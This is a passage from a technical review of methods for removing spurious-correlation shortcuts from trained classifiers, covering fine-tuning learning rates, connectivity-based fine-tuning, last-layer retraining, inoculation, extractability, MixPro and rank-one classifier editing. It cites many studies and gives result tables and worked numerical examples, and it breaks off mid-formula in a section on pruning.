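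Large learning rates change the rule mainly by moving the weights further. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that, in a small language model, the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning was roughly proportional to the learning rate. Similarly, *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) found that a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 stayed linearly connected to its starting point when fine-tuned at a rate below or moderately above the pretraining rate, but moved to a new basin at a much higher rate.

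Moving so far can destroy what pretraining achieved. Lubana and colleagues warn that a large learning rate distorts the pretrained features so heavily that fine-tuning needs about as many examples as training from scratch. When they fine-tuned at a large rate on 2,500 cue-free images, the network learned to ignore the box, but its accuracy on box-free images was often so poor that they left these results out of their comparison. The loss in accuracy may be as much as 28 points, the gap between medium-rate fine-tuning and training from scratch on the same images.

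Sadrtdinov and colleagues saw the same problem when they fine-tuned ResNet-50s in repeated cycles. Higher learning rates or longer cycles took the networks out of the basin, and their accuracy fell further with each cycle. In large language models, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that all the common fine-tuning settings it tested kept models within the original basin, and that larger learning rates made models more likely to lose earlier abilities. Pretraining also affects how freely a developer can choose the fine-tuning learning rate. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) found that pretraining at a rate within a certain range led to a basin of good solutions, which fine-tuning could then reach at any of the rates tested.

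When the data contain counterexamples, large learning rates also reduce the network's reliance on shortcuts. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found this effect across many datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Their explanation is that large steps make the network's scores grow quickly, so while it still uses the shortcut, it becomes confidently wrong on the counterexamples, which then dominate the loss.

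The two-weight classifier from earlier shows how strong this effect can be. With a core weight of 1 and a shortcut weight of 4, the loss is 3.05 on a counterexample and 0.0067 on an ordinary picture, a ratio of about 450. Doubling both weights raises the ratio to about 130,000. A cue-free set contains no counterexamples, so training on it can't benefit in this way. Barsbey and colleagues trained most of their networks from random weights and did not test whether a large rate helps correct an existing shortcut, but their results suggest that the best rate for a correction set depends on what it contains.

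### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If small steps leave the old rule in place and large ones ruin the features, a developer might instead push the network out of its basin in a chosen direction. Lubana and colleagues designed a method for this, connectivity-based fine-tuning. It requires the pretrained weights θ_old, a small cue-free set D_free, and the original training data D_cue, in which the cue is still present. With K classes, it minimises

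CE(θ; D_free) + B + I/K,

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the small set, and it teaches the network to label cue-free images correctly.

The second term is the barrier loss:

B = average over t of |1 − CE((1 − t)·θ + t·θ_old; D_cue)|.

At each step, the method picks a random point t on the straight path between the new weights and the old ones, measures the loss there on the original data, and pushes that loss towards 1. A loss of 1 means the network gives the correct label a probability of about 37%, so at that point it does badly on images that the old network classified well. The target has to be finite because cross-entropy can grow without limit. The method draws t from a bell curve centred on 0.5 and cut off at 0 and 1, so that the barrier of high loss forms around the middle of the path.

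The third term is the invariance loss:

I = Σₖ ‖mₖ(θ; D_cue) − mₖ(θ; D_free)‖²,

where mₖ is the average list of features for images of class k. It pulls together the average features of, for example, planes with the box and planes without it. The barrier loss only makes the new network differ from the old one, while the invariance loss specifies that the difference should be in the response to the cue. The two sets do not have to contain the same pictures.

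Lubana and colleagues tested the method in the experiment described earlier, with 2,500 box-free images and 47,500 pretraining images, 60% of which had the box. The table compares its test accuracy (%) with that of four alternatives. In the last column, lower is better and chance is about 10%.

| Method | Box removed | Box kept | Box randomised | Picture swapped, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
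| Fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

All five methods did about equally well on box-free images, but only connectivity-based fine-tuning stopped the network from using the box. Training the last layer first, which Kumar and colleagues proposed to reduce feature distortion, did not help here. It protects the existing features, which included the response to the box.

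The results were weaker on CIFAR-100, where the box's colour and position together indicated which of the 100 classes an image belonged to. With the cue in 60% of pretraining images, the new method scored 36.4% on randomised boxes, compared with 12.8% for medium-rate fine-tuning and 12.1% for last-layer retraining. The new method still followed the box on 14.6% of swapped pictures, compared with 1% expected by chance. With the cue in 90% of pretraining images, it followed the box 46% of the time.

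Lubana and colleagues also removed each added loss in turn, using a version of Dominoes in which the cue is a picture of clothing attached to a CIFAR-10 image. These are the accuracies on randomised cues, again with the cue in 60% of pretraining images.

| | Both losses | No barrier loss | No invariance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.4 | 17.5 | 36.5 |
| Dominoes | 67.5 | 63.2 | 41.8 |

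The researchers conclude that both losses are necessary, but on CIFAR-10 either one alone achieved most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, and on Dominoes the invariance loss did so without a barrier. Some dependence on the cue remained without the barrier loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93% with the box in its usual place and 75.8% without the box. The barrier was clearly essential only on CIFAR-100. Part of the method's success therefore probably comes from showing the network images with the cue during fine-tuning, rather than from the shape of the loss landscape.

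Lubana and colleagues suggest that the Dominoes result was poor without the invariance loss because the network had learned to treat the cue as evidence against its usual class. If so, a matching cue should lower accuracy more than a random one. But accuracy was almost the same with a matching cue (40.4%) as with a random one (41.8%), compared with 74.2% with no cue. It seems more likely that any clothing picture disrupted the network.

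### Why last-layer retraining failed here

When Lubana and colleagues retrained the last layer on cue-free images, the model scored only 36.3% with randomised boxes. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained it on balanced sets and brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to about 93%. The choice of data is probably the main reason the results differ.

For their baseline, they replaced the last layer with a random one and trained it for 100 passes on the 2,500 cue-free images. If the frozen network had separate features for the box and the object, the new layer's weights on the box features would receive no gradient and would keep their random starting values. The box would then push predictions towards random classes, so they would match the box's usual class about 10% of the time.

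In fact, they matched it 57.1% of the time. This suggests many features responded to both an object and the box for the same class, like the feature x + 4a in the earlier example. A last layer that used such a feature to detect the object also relied on the box.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* finds that retraining helps only with better-balanced data, based partly on a controlled experiment. The researchers kept the amount of data constant and varied the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common groups. They did this separately for the data used to train the whole network and the held-out data used to retrain the last layer. On both Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance.

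The comparison with connectivity-based fine-tuning was also uneven, because that method used the 47,500 original images as well as the 2,500 cue-free ones, while the other methods fine-tuned only on the cue-free images. A fairer test would have given last-layer retraining a balanced set, which the researchers could have made by adding boxes in random places to the 2,500 images. Their experiment shows that last-layer retraining can fail on cue-free data, but it does not contradict the method's success on balanced data.

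### Tests on natural photographs

Lubana and colleagues used only artificial cues and left natural images to future work. Salman, Jain and colleagues had already found similar failures with natural cues in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022). They trained a network to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which people always appeared with the dogs and never with the cats, then fine-tuned it on photographs of dogs and cats without people. The network remained highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether fine-tuning updated only the last layer or every layer.

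In another experiment, they trained a network to classify faces as old or young on data that overrepresented older men and younger women. After they fine-tuned it only on women, with equal numbers of old and young, it still tended to classify men as old. This happened with both last-layer retraining and full fine-tuning.

Last-layer retraining left the network biased even when men were added to balance the set, although Kirichenko and colleagues succeeded with the same method on hair colour in CelebA. One possible reason is that the signs of age and gender in a face overlap more than those of hair colour and gender, so the frozen features may mix age and gender more.

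Full fine-tuning can succeed in such cases. Salman and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet with a yellow square added to some of the dog photographs, then fine-tuned it for other classification tasks. When the square appeared equally often in every class of the new data, full fine-tuning removed the network's sensitivity to it, but last-layer retraining did not remove it completely. When the new data lacked the square, some sensitivity remained after both methods. The labels changed in this experiment, so it is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning with a fixed label set.

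Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic about natural data. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, they found that fine-tuned networks can inherit spurious correlations from pretraining, but that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data can correct this, often with a negligible effect on performance.

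## How many examples are enough

The number of examples needed to replace a shortcut varies. In the experiment with patched automobiles, fine-tuning on 50 images that included counterexamples removed most of the network's sensitivity to the patch. In Lubana and colleagues' experiment, a similar network still followed the box after fine-tuning on 2,500 cue-free images. The number needed depends on what the examples contain, how hard the core feature is to learn compared with the cue, how strongly the cue still predicts the label in the new data, and how much of the network the developer trains.

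### Inoculation by fine-tuning

The simplest way to find out whether a small set is enough is to try it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this into a systematic test for text models in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They started with a model that did well on an ordinary dataset but badly on a challenge dataset that other researchers had built to defeat such models. They fine-tuned the model on a few challenge examples and stopped when accuracy on held-out ordinary examples had not improved for five passes. Then they tested it on new examples of both kinds, and repeated this with sets of different sizes.

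They distinguish three outcomes:

1. The gap closes. The model does about as well on the challenge examples as on the ordinary ones, and its ordinary accuracy holds. The original data probably lacked variety, since the model could learn the missing cases easily.
2. Neither score changes. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a weakness in the model itself.
3. Ordinary accuracy falls, whatever happens to the challenge score. The new data conflict with the old in some way.

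All three occurred with two networks that predate BERT, ESIM and the decomposable attention model. Both had trained on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI.

| Challenge dataset | How it differs from MultiNLI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Gap closed |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Gap closed |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt words | Little change |
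| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | Gap closed, but ordinary accuracy fell |

The negation dataset comes closest to correcting a shortcut, because it exploits the link between words such as "not" and the label "contradiction". The added phrase doesn't change the meaning, so the correct label stays the same. After fine-tuning on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MultiNLI training set, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap and kept its ordinary accuracy.

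The test scores may overstate how much the rule changed. The negation examples used for fine-tuning and testing all contain the same phrase, so a network could score well by learning only to ignore that phrase, and still treat "never" as a sign of contradiction elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues found a clear case of this problem in the numerical reasoning data. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the other network with 750, which seems too few to learn arithmetic. But three simple rules could score above 80%. For example, 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". The networks had probably replaced one shortcut with another. The same may have happened in a reading-comprehension task with a misleading sentence at the end of every passage. After 400 examples, the BiDAF network closed more than 60% of the gap,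 probably by ignoring the last sentence, and its score on ordinary passages fell by 7%.

The second outcome is also harder to interpret than it looks. On length mismatch, ESIM started only 2.5 points below its ordinary accuracy, so it had little room to improve. A flat result with a few hundred examples also doesn't show whether many more would help.

### Extractability and evidence

Inoculation finds the number of examples by trial. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict it from two quantities. They studied text classifiers with one core feature, which always determines the label, and one cue, which usually accompanies it. The fine-tuning data contained examples with both features, examples with neither, and some with only the cue. The last kind are counterexamples, and their share of the data is the evidence against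 the shortcut:

evidence = (examples with the cue but not the core feature) / (all examples).

The other quantity is extractability, which reflects how quickly a classifier that starts from the pretrained weights learns to detect a feature. Lovering and colleagues measure it by minimum description length, or MDL. They divide a labelled dataset into blocks, train on the first block, record how well the classifier predicts the labels in the second, then train on both and predict the third, and so on. With two equally likely labels, the total cost in bits is

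MDL = n₁ + Σₖ Σᵢ −log₂ pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where n₁ is the number of examples in the first block, which cost one bit each because the classifier can only guess. The inner sum runs over the examples in block k + 1, and pₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label after training on the first k blocks. The easier a feature is to extract, the lower its MDL. Relative extractability is MDL(cue) divided by MDL(core feature), so a value above 1 means that the core feature is easier to learn than the cue.

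Suppose 64 examples are split into blocks of 8, 8, 16 and 32. The classifier learns the cue from the first block and afterwards gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, so each label takes 0.0145 bits to encode. The cue's MDL is 8 + 56 × 0.0145 ≈ 8.8 bits. For the core feature, the classifier is still guessing on the second block, then gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on the third and 0.9 on the fourth. Its MDL is 8 + 8 + 16 × 0.737 + 32 × 0.152 ≈ 32.7 bits. The relative extractability is 8.8/32.7 ≈ 0.27, so we should expect the classifier to need a fair number of counterexamples before it prefers the core feature.

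MDL differs from decodability, which Kirichenko and colleagues tested with large balanced sets and frozen features. A feature can be decodable with high accuracy and still have a high MDL if the classifier needs many examples to learn it.

Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on a small network without pretraining, using 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, relative extractability was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 200 sequences (0.1% of the data) were counterexamples. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network kept relying on the cue even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

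They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. They built 20 combinations of a grammatical rule and a cue. In one, the rule was subject–verb agreement and the cue was that grammatical sentences start with certain words. Each training set had about 2,000 sentences, of which between 0.1% and 50% (roughly 2 to 1,000) were counterexamples. For each combination, they recorded the lowest share of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect, with an F-score above 0.99. They compared this share with relative extractability using a rank correlation, which is −1 if combinations with easier core features always need fewer counterexamples.

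| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

When the core feature was easier to extract than the cue, the models tended to learn the intended rule with no counterexamples at all.

We can't convert these results directly into the number of examples needed to correct a classifier. The models started from general language pretraining and learned the cue and the core feature in the same run, so they had no established shortcut to unlearn. The size of the training set was also fixed, so the number of counterexamples and their share of the data rose together. If 20 counterexamples are enough among 2,000 sentences, we can't tell whether they would be enough among 200,000. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis suggests that they might not be, because a network that classifies most examples correctly using the shortcut has little error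 left to learn the core feature from. Lovering and colleagues also point out that they have not shown that extractability causes the difference.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, where they trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of correct labels. The model had to continue a film review positively if the prompt had the core feature and negatively if it didn't. For three core features of increasing difficulty, it needed counterexample shares of 1%, 5% and 50% to get a high reward on counterexamples. But with the hardest feature and a large share of counterexamples, its reward fell sharply on prompts that had both the cue and the core feature. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Adding more counterexamples of one kind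 can therefore replace the shortcut with another wrong rule.

The 2026 post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* tests what a more recent model learns without any counterexamples. It fine-tunes Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on passages in which two features match the label perfectly. When one class was Spanish code and the other English prose, the classifier learned to go by language, so it grouped English code with English prose and Spanish prose with Spanish code. The post repeats this with 37 features in 663 pairs and gives each feature a strength, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two strengths correctly predicted which feature the classifier would follow for 92.4% of the pairs not used to fit the strengths.

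The strengths measured with a linear classifier on frozen activations correlated only weakly with those from full fine-tuning, so a quick test on frozen features may be a poor guide to how many examples full fine-tuning will need. The post also found that naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it. For language models, an instruction might therefore replace some counterexamples, though the post doesn't measure how many. The author gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct.

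### Bias inherited from pretraining

Wang and Russakovsky measured how the required number of images varies with the task. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights to recognise gender in CelebA photographs, then fine-tuned all its layers to recognise another attribute, such as earrings. For comparison, they did the same with networks first trained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without the attribute whom the classifier labels as having it.

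With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender-trained network was no more biased than the comparison networks on seven of eleven attributes, but it was more biased on earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags. The researchers then varied the number of images from 16 to about 130,000 for earrings, the least affected of these four, and eye bags, the most affected. The gender-trained network became about as fair as the comparison network at around 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags. These numbers are rough, since the network still showed some extra bias on earrings at 1,024 images in the first experiment.

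At that point the inherited bias had disappeared, but the classifier could still be biased. Earrings and eye bags correlate with gender in CelebA, and all the networks learned some of that correlation from the fine-tuning images.

Attributes tended to inherit more bias when they correlated more strongly with gender in the fine-tuning data and when they had lower salience, meaning a network learned them less easily compared with gender. These results come from a regression on the eleven attributes, each at its natural correlation and at an artificial one. The estimates are imprecise (the effect of correlation was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 3.85), but the direction agrees with Lovering and colleagues' account, in which a core feature that is hard to learn needs more evidence against the cue.

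A developer can't easily make eye bags more salient but can change their correlation with gender in the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with 1,024 images and a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels. They varied the share of women among people with eye bags in the fine-tuning data but kept the test data the same, with a share of 20%. AUC, in the table, is the chance that the classifier scores a random person with eye bags higher than a random person without them.

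| Women's share of people with eye bags | New images: AUC | New images: bias | Reweighted images: AUC | Reweighted images: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Raising the share from 20% to 30% cut the bias by about 40% without lowering the AUC. Reweighting existing images had a similar but smaller effect, presumably because it adds no new examples of the rarer combinations. With only 128 images, the researchers needed larger changes in the share to reduce the bias.

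Wang and Russakovsky believe that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze some layers. That can't be the whole explanation, since Salman and colleagues also found that bias survived full fine-tuning when the new data lacked the cue. Another likely reason is that Wang and Russakovsky's data included counterexamples, since it contained both men and women with and without the attribute.

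The study is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning that keeps the same labels. The gender-trained network had features for gender but no rule for eye bags, and its last layer had to be trained from scratch. A classifier that already used gender to predict eye bags might need more images, because its last layer would start out relying on it.

### Mixing a few new examples with old ones

When a developer has only a handful of new examples, the old training data can help to stretch them. Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, proposed a method for this called MixPro. It freezes the feature extractor and pairs each old (source) image with a random new (target) image of the same class. It then averages their feature lists:

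mixed features = (1 − s) · f(source image) + s · f(target image),

where s is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The mixed example keeps the label that the two images share. Finally, MixPro trains a new last layer on the mixed examples, of which there are as many as there are source images. The flames-and-lighters method, by contrast, blended images from different classes.

Mixing target images into the source data can weaken or reverse the correlation between background and label. In the notation of the two-weight classifier, y·a is +1 when the background matches the bird and −1 when it doesn't. If 95% of the source images have matching backgrounds, y·a averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 across them. It averages zero in a balanced target set, so if target images make up a fraction s of the mixed data, the overall average is 0.9(1 − s), which approaches zero as s grows. If the target images are all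 counterexamples, the overall average is 0.9(1 − s) − s, which reaches zero at s ≈ 0.47. Above that, the background predicts the opposite label, and the classifier may learn the shortcut in reverse.

Using only target images, with s = 1, removes the old correlation but makes overfitting more likely, because a classifier with thousands of features can memorise accidental details of four photographs. MixPro combines each photograph with many different source images, so those details affect the classifier less. Xue and colleagues showed that, in a linear model of the problem, an intermediate s gives the lowest error. The best value rises as the cue becomes more reliable in the source data, and falls as the target examples become fewer or noisier.

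With two examples per class (four images in all for Waterbirds), MixPro beat four other methods, including last-layer retraining on target images alone, by an average of 4.3% across eight image datasets. With four per class, the advantage was 3.9%. Five of the datasets involve changes other than shortcuts, such as a new hospital or a different style of picture.

The advantage shrinks as new examples accumulate. On sketches from seven classes, Xue and colleagues compared MixPro with an existing method that adjusts a network's normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside it. These are the accuracies in per cent:

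| New sketches per class | Normalisation method | MixPro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| 5 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| 10 | 79.4 | 79.5 |

Most few-shot results also depend on a large labelled validation set from the new distribution, which researchers use to choose settings such as s. A developer with four images doesn't have one, so Xue and colleagues also chose the settings by splitting the few target examples in half and testing on each half in turn. Accuracy usually fell by less than 10%, and MixPro was still the best method. A version of MixPro that stores only the average features of each class, instead of every source image, did slightly worse but still beat the other methods.

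Like last-layer retraining, MixPro works only if the frozen features already contain the core feature.

### Recent vision-language and language models

Developers increasingly use general models that answer questions about images instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions on which a misleading cue had probably caused such a model to answer wrongly. In one typical case, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining. For each question, the researchers also generated ten synthetic images with the same cue.

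They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on about 70% of the questions and tested them on questions with other cues, so fine-tuning had to teach the models something more general than to ignore umbrellas. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original misleading questions and on ordinary ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary |
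|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| About 87 real misleading images | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| About 870 synthetic misleading images | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Synthetic misleading and ordinary images | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary images only | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |

Fine-tuning Qwen on about 870 images more than doubled its accuracy on unseen cues but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 14 points. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the total number of images constant and raised the share of misleading ones in steps from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, accuracy on misleading questions rose and ordinary accuracy fell. Each test used only about 25 of the original misleading questions, so small differences between results are unreliable.

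Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to attend to the whole scene, and that they normally depend on shortcuts for part of their accuracy. A less favourable explanation is that the models learned to reject whatever answer the most prominent clue suggests, since that clue points to a wrong answer in every misleading image. This rule would improve accuracy on unseen misleading cues but reduce it on ordinary questions, where the prominent clue is usually right. It would be a general version of the reversed shortcut that can result from training on counterexamples alone. The researchers also generated matching images without the misleading cue when selecting the questions, and testing the fine-tuned models on such images would help decide between the two explanations.

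With language models, a developer can also put counterexamples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) gave Llama 3 8B a shortcut by fine-tuning it on 200 examples, the longest from one class and the shortest from the other. They then countered this length bias with 16 examples in the prompt that had the opposite pattern. In models they had not fine-tuned, around eight examples in the prompt were generally enough to create a length bias, and the effect usually grew as the number rose towards 32. Schoch and Ji chose the most extreme lengths available, so more typical examples would probably have weaker effects. Since the weights don't change, the shortcut will presumably return once the developer removes the examples.

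### Comparing the numbers

The table sets these results beside those from earlier sections.

| Study | Examples | Number | What was trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stable but Wrong*, CIFAR-10 | Clean automobiles and counterexamples | 50 | Biased network, with ordinary images mixed in | Patch changed about 10% of predictions, down from 34% |
| Lubana and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Cue-free | 2,500 | All layers | Network followed the box on 83% of swapped pictures |
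| Delzer and Bender, four tasks | Balanced, reused from training | 32 | Last layer | Worst-group accuracy of 60.5% at most |
| Lee and colleagues, Waterbirds | Balanced | 400 | All layers | Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 88.0% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Waterbirds | Balanced, held-out | About 500 per fit | Last layer | Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, negation | One added phrase | 100 | Text classifier | Over 90% of the gap closed |
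| Lovering and colleagues, grammar | Counterexamples among about 2,000 sentences | 0 to 1,000 | All layers | Fewer needed when the core feature was easier to extract |
| Wang and Russakovsky, CelebA | Men and women, new label | 512 or 4,096 | All layers | Inherited bias disappeared |
| Xue and colleagues, eight datasets | New distribution, mixed with old data | 2 to 16 per class | Last layer | Better than other few-shot methods |
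| Yang and colleagues, Qwen | Synthetic misleading images | About 870 | Vision-language model | Accuracy on unseen cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4% |

The two Waterbirds rows are the most comparable. Both studies corrected a biased ResNet-50 with a few hundred balanced images and reached similar accuracies from very different starting accuracies. The Delzer and Bender row also concerns balanced sets and worst-group accuracy, but those networks had no ImageNet pretraining and had already been trained on the correction images.

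Both CIFAR-10 rows involve a ResNet-18 and images with a small added patch or box. The cues and the measures of the shortcut differ, so the size of the difference between the two results isn't meaningful. Still, the set without the cue had much less effect than the other, despite being fifty times as large.

The studies in the other rows tested different questions. Lovering and colleagues' models had no established shortcut, Wang and Russakovsky changed the labels, and Yang and colleagues' questions each had their own set of answers. Liu and colleagues kept the labels fixed, but all 100 of their examples repeated one phrase. A developer whose counterexamples vary as much as real photographs or sentences will probably need more.

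## Editing the rule directly instead of fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples and gradient descent determines the weight changes. A developer who already knows what is wrong with a rule can try to calculate the change instead, sometimes from a single pair of images.

### Rewriting one association in a layer

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, adapted a method that Bau and colleagues had built for image generators, where it could replace every dome in the generated pictures with a tree. Their running example for classifiers is a car with wooden wheels, which a network trained on ordinary wheels may fail to recognise. The edit has five steps:

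1. Choose a concept, such as a wheel, and a picture x that contains it. Mark where the wheel is.
2. Make a copy x′ that differs only in the concept, for example by giving the car wooden wheels.
3. Choose a layer with weights W. Run x′ through the network and save the layer's inputs at the wheel's position. These are the keys k*, which represent a wooden wheel.
4. Run x through the network and save the layer's outputs at the same position. These are the values v*, which represent an ordinary wheel.
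5. Change W so that the layer turns the keys into the values. Later layers then receive roughly what they would receive for an ordinary wheel.

Many changes to W would do this. To disturb other concepts as little as possible, the method solves

minimise over Λ: Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈S ‖v*ᵢⱼ − f(k*ᵢⱼ; W′)‖, with W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ,

where f is the layer, S is the set of positions that the wheel covers, and d is the main direction of the keys. C is the sum of k·kᵀ over the keys k of other concepts. The update has rank one, meaning that it is a single column of numbers, Λ, multiplied by a single row. The row is fixed in advance, and the factor C⁻¹ turns it away from directions that other concepts use heavily.

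Suppose the layer has one output, which signals a wheel, and each key has two numbers, one for wheel shape and one for wooden texture. With W = (1, −1), the output is 1 for an ordinary wheel (1, 0) but 0 for a wooden one (1, 1). If the other keys include nine ordinary wheels for every wooden surface, C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and the update is (0.1, 0.9). The new weights are (1.1, −0.1), which give 1 for a wooden wheel and 1.1 for an ordinary one. Without C⁻¹, the update would be (0.5, 0.5), which would raise the output for an ordinary wheel to 1.5. But even the better update raises the output for a wooden fence (0, 1) from −1 to −0.1.

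### How editing compares with fine-tuning

The first test used VGG16, an ImageNet classifier that did badly on snowy scenes. It labelled a motor scooter as a snowmobile and a traffic light as a snowplow. Santurkar and colleagues took one picture of a police van, replaced the road with snow, and edited a layer so that it treated snowy road like ordinary road. On real photographs of seven other classes in snowy scenes, the edit improved accuracy on several of them, while fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. After the edit, accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow fell only from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images.

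The second test used CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to written labels. A piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made CLIP label a teapot as an iPod. An edit that mapped the written word to a blank area, again using one pair of images, corrected every such error in the test, which had only six images. Fine-tuning also corrected many of the errors but damaged the model elsewhere. In some cases, the fine-tuned model linked the word to the class of the fine-tuning picture or recognised fewer real iPods.

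For a larger test, the researchers automated the making of pairs. One model located a concept such as grass or a wheel in ordinary photographs, and another repainted it in a new style, such as snow or wood. Each method received a few examples from a single class. The score was the share of errors corrected,

(errors before − errors after) / errors before,

counted on pictures that the network had classified correctly before the repainting. Only settings that lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.25% were eligible.

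With three pairs, editing reduced errors in other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points. It also reduced errors on textures not in the pairs, such as other kinds of wood. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class that supplied the examples, but in other classes it typically caused more errors than it fixed.

The result relied on more data than the three pairs used for the edit, because Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and other settings using 30% of the remaining repainted images, including images from other classes. The comparison also puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage. When every example has the same label, fine-tuning can lower the loss by linking the new texture to that label, much as training only on waterbirds on land eventually reverses the background shortcut. Editing avoids this problem because it uses no labels.

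In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared rewriting with a closer alternative, in which gradient descent adjusts a layer until its outputs for x and x′ match. They used the same kinds of snow and repainting tasks, then measured accuracy on images with added blur, noise and similar corruptions. All the editing methods lowered accuracy, but rewriting lowered it less than gradient descent on the same kind of pairs. A simpler low-rank update had part of the same effect, so some of the benefit comes from restricting the size of the change. They did not test whether the simpler update carries over to other classes.

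In *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, Kim and Do (2025) criticise earlier editing methods for relying on object masks. Rewriting did not need a mask at the matching stage, where using the whole image worked better. However, someone still has to locate the concept in the image to make the altered copy.

### Removing a cue or replacing it

The snow edit helped the classifier but left its shortcut in place. Santurkar and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers use such shortcuts, for example relying on the road to recognise racing cars. The edit makes the classifier treat snow as road, so its old rule applies to more pictures. The iPod edit removes a shortcut by mapping the cue to a blank.

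The two-weight classifier from earlier, with a core weight of 1 and a background weight of 4, shows why this choice matters. If an edit maps water to land, a is −1 in every picture, so every waterbird scores 1 − 4 = −3 and gets the wrong label. If edits map both water and land to plain grey, a is 0, so the score depends only on the bird, even though the background weight is still 4.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) applies rank-one edits to spurious correlations in this second way, by pairing a picture that contains the cue with a cleaned copy. The network already produces the right features for the clean copy, so the edit only has to make it produce those features when the cue is present. The paper also argues that always editing the same layer limits what the edits can achieve, which fits the finding that different cues are encoded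 in different layers.

### Pruning what clean data do not use

A developer may have no pictures of the cue, or may not know that it exists, especially if someone else trained the network. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) presents a method for this case. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

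The method needs a small set of cue-free images that the network classifies correctly, apparently for the right reasons. It multiplies the activation aᵢ of each neuron by

cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ),

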